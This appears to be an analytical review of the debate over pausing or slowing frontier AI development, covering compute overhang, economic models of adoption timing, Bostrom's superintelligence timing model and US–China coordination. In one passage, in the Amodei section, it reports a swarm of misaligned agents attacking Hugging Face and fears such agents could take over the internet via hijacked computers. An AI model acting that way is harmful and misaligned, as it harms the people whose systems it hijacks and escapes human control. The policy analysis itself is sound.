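Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a delay followed by faster progress is bad for society. Researchers make AI safe by testing a method on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause confines them to existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 and weaker ones. When the pause ends, better models arrive in quick succession, so researchers have the least time to correct faults when the faults are most dangerous. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such rapid jumps.

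As evidence, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thinks this work helped very little and spread some misleading ideas. But researchers would be much better equipped during a pause today, because they could keep testing models that already act as agents.

Belrose also estimates the overhang. If the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.5 years and software does not improve, hardware becomes 16 times better during a ten-year pause. At the rates used in the last section, effective compute grows about 29-fold a year, so a factor of 16 is about ten months of normal progress. If developers also kept buying chips, and their stock grew by 2.3x a year throughout the pause, the overhang would be about two and a half years.

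Belrose thinks a gradual ending would not fully solve the problem. Developers would still get access to better chips faster than they would have without the pause, and governments might abandon the schedule once countries outside the pause began to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, includes the related objection that the companies most likely to obey a pause are the ones that care most about safety.

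Some arguments against a pause don't depend on overhang. Belrose would oppose even a successful global pause, because the institutions that enforced it could become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warns that a temporary moratorium can become a lasting ban, as has happened with some other technologies. No rush would follow a permanent ban, but society would never get the benefits of more capable AI.

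### What a year is worth, and when

Supporters of slowing AI development can accept Belrose's account of how researchers learn and still favour a pause. The burst of progress afterwards may be small, especially if developers take years to catch up. The pause also adds time overall unless developers recover all the lost progress. For example, if they recover 1.3 years of progress after a two-year pause, dangerous systems still arrive about eight months later than they would have without it.

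Governments could also use the time to prepare. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, is hopeful, with very low confidence, that even a weakly enforced ban that did not cover chips or algorithms would lead to better protective measures, by showing other countries how serious the threat was. But AI Impacts points out that steady progress also helps governments and auditors prepare, by giving them weaker systems to practise on. An institution might do little during a pause and act only when it sees what the next model can do.

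AI Impacts sums up the disagreement as how much better it is to have two years of progress spread over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. It expects time to be worth more late in AI development, when researchers have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. This is a reason to pause late, and a reason not to pause early if rapid progress will follow.

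The question is therefore whether an extra year of research on today's models is worth more or less than the research time lost if progress later speeds up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the answer has changed since 2023. Slowing down made little sense then, he writes, because studying the dangers of agents in those models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models about how AI goes wrong. Amodei and Belrose agree that safety research needs capable models, so the 2023 argument for not slowing down until such models existed can support slowing down in 2026.

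### Waiting for harms to show themselves

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, compare an old technology of quality Q_O with a new one of quality Q_N that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which arrives at a rate of λ per year. The damage is d times the output of each sector that uses the new technology, and with probability η a sector can't switch back to the old one.

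In the simplest version, a sector should adopt the new technology once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)],

where ρ is the discount rate and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. Each year without one makes society more confident that none is coming, so μ falls and more sectors should adopt.

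Suppose that the new technology is twice as productive as the old, a disaster would do damage equal to three times the new technology's output, and half of all sectors could not switch back. The probability that a disaster is coming starts at 30%, and if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10% a year. The discount rate is 8%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 5% a year, a sector should wait about eight years before adopting it. If it improves by 7%, the sector should wait about 16 years.

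Faster progress lengthens the wait for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. Private firms would adopt the technology too soon if they bore only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Their result depends on society learning just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. The technology keeps improving while it sits unused, so a society that waits eight years adopts the same version it would have had by then anyway. The model therefore includes a complete overhang, and waiting is still worthwhile. But it describes delayed use rather than delayed training, and in it a sudden switch to a much better version causes no harm of its own.

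### Learning about harms by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that society can discover a harm only by using AI and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

There are two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each, but also causes harm d if AI turns out to be harmful, and d is larger than b. If society uses AI at a level x between 0 and 1 in the first period, it discovers any harm with probability x. When it can reverse its choice, it stops using AI once it discovers harm. Full use from the start is then worth

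b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the value gives a plus.)

The table shows the best level of first-period use when b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9:

| Probability that AI is harmful | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
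|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 78% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

When the probability of harm is 40%, society expects to lose 0.2 from using AI in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). Society should begin only if it can stop later, because what it learns is then worth the expected loss.

Belrose argues that researchers find faults by working with capable systems, so holding those systems back also delays finding their faults. This is close to the reversible case. Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, many of which a government could limit after seeing them. Losing control of a model might be irreversible, and if so, the argument for learning quickly by using it is much weaker.

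A pause on large training runs falls between the cases the two models describe. People go on using existing AI, so society keeps learning about the harms it causes. But during the pause, the only way to learn about harms that only more capable AI would cause is through laboratory work on weaker systems.

### Bostrom's timing of superintelligence

AI that arrives sooner might save people who would die during a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares these deaths with the risk that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, kills everyone.

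In the basic model, people face a constant yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40, which gives them 40 more years on average. A successful launch lowers the rate to 1/1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. The probability p that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. Waiting raises life expectancy as long as

p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁,

where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. The best waiting time is

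(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. It depends on both the initial risk and how quickly the risk falls:

| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

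The longest waits make sense when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress may make waiting pointless. Percentage reductions in risk are relative here, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45%.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. Until researchers have the system that matters, they can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work, so safety improves very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year before progress slows. In many versions of this model, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach that system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully.

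The result depends on counting only people alive now and on assuming that they will gain very long lives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves future generations to later work.

Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. At 0.75%, the wait for an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to more than 11 years. Neither constant rate is accurate, because the risk of death rises with age. But for a delay of a few years, the share of people who die during the delay is the more relevant figure, which favours Carlsmith's number.

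A similar comparison works for humanity as a whole. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If superintelligence would remove both that risk and ordinary death, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Carlsmith expects safety research to achieve this for at least the first few years of delay.

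### Adding an overhang

Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire but leaves it out of the formulas. A small change to the basic model brings it in. Suppose that developers recover a share κ (kappa) of each year of a pause by moving faster afterwards. Safety research lowers the risk at a rate r₁ with today's models and r₂ with the later ones. A year of pause then adds a year of research at r₁ but takes away κ years at r₂. The launch is only 1 − κ years late, so fewer people die waiting for it. Extending the pause is worthwhile, approximately, when

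p × (r₁ − κr₂) > (1 − κ) × (1 − p) × m₀.

If a later year is no more useful than a year now, an overhang reduces the pause's benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it doesn't turn a good pause into a bad one. If a later year is more useful, the pause raises the risk it was meant to lower whenever κ is greater than r₁/r₂.

The next table gives the change in catastrophe risk for each year of pause, in percentage points, when the initial risk is 20% and r₁ is 10% a year. The shares recovered are rough values from the last section. They assume that each restriction lasts two years and ends suddenly, and that developers use the entire overhang.

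| Restriction | Share recovered | Later year equally useful | Twice as useful | Three times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overhang | 0% | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Research capped at 15% of compute | 30% | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Fixed ceiling on compute per run | 55% | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Pause on large runs only | 65% | −0.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 |

Belrose's conclusion therefore follows if developers recover most of the delay and a later year is at least twice as useful as a year now. For a restriction that slows research itself, later years would have to be more than three times as useful. The time lost may also be less valuable than the table assumes, because if the pause ends well before models become dangerous, developers will rush through an earlier and less critical stage.

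A government could also make developers use the overhang for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose compute doubles every six months and which normally uses half of it for capabilities research. After waiting a year, the company has four times as much compute and can follow its original capabilities path with an eighth of it. If it uses the rest for safety research or serving customers, it stays a year behind its original schedule.

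In Gan's scenario, the company first devotes all its compute to safety research and then develops new models at the original speed. In one version, it also continues to devote to safety all the compute that this development doesn't need. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These results depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. They also depend on early safety research helping to protect much more capable models later, which Belrose doubts. A developer would still have to resist using the spare compute to catch up.

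### Amodei and the limited slowdown

Amodei supports slower progress but rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are very large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

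The main objection is that Amodei asks for too little time. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. If they need many years, the US lead over China is too short. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, according to Gan, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Lifland also thinks Amodei relies too little on coordination with China.

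### The AI Futures Project and a pause by treaty

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

Such a pause would leave little overhang, but a ban on research is hard to verify. Carlsmith thinks countries could monitor chips and large data centres well enough to hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. But ruling out secret work on algorithms everywhere would require surveillance that would be frightening in itself. For a slowdown of decades, Carlsmith considers the difficulty of restricting algorithms a potentially fatal problem.

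International inspectors would also have trouble deciding when development could safely continue. To judge a new American model, they might need to see the methods behind it, and the United States would expect those methods to reach China. An agreement that only bans development avoids this problem at first, but the countries still need some way to end the ban.

### Forethought and the US compute lead

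Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the ninefold US lead in compute makes it feasible to slow down. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the competitor's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

Slowing down might not delay progress much, because a steadier pace could avoid some setbacks like OpenAI's forced halts. It would also give companies time to protect their models and methods, which matters because a technical lead is worth little if China can quickly steal it.

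Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while US companies keep theirs separate. If three equally large Chinese developers combined, the leading US company's advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold. By the relationship Parrack uses, the US company's research would then be only about 8% faster. Export controls might also fail, which would reduce the advantage in chips itself.

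With its lead in compute, the US could slow down for longer than it could halt completely before China caught up. If US methods did not improve and Chinese ones improved by 3x a year, China could make up for a ninefold disadvantage in compute in two years. At 6x a year, it would take about 15 months. Chinese developers might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but the lead would probably still not last the many years that Lifland wants.

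### Carlsmith and the ability to stop

Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years, and wants governments to prepare the means to do so even if they don't use them yet. His main doubts are about how restraint would work in practice. Compliance would be hard to verify, an international regime could concentrate power in a single project or country, and a badly designed one could help authoritarian governments catch up. He also mentions overhang, but as a less central concern.

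Two rivals may have more reason to cooperate than people often assume. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, your country has a reason to rush too. But if the eventual risk falls to 10% when both hold back, rushing would raise it by 40 percentage points. Each country then prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to do the same. That trust could still fail if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

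Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), disagree with Carlsmith about how to use the time gained by a delay. They don't think people are currently intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, even with a few years of research, so they would use a much longer ban to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing that to take more than a decade and doubts that a ban would last that long. He therefore thinks researchers should use whatever time they get to work on alignment with AI's help.
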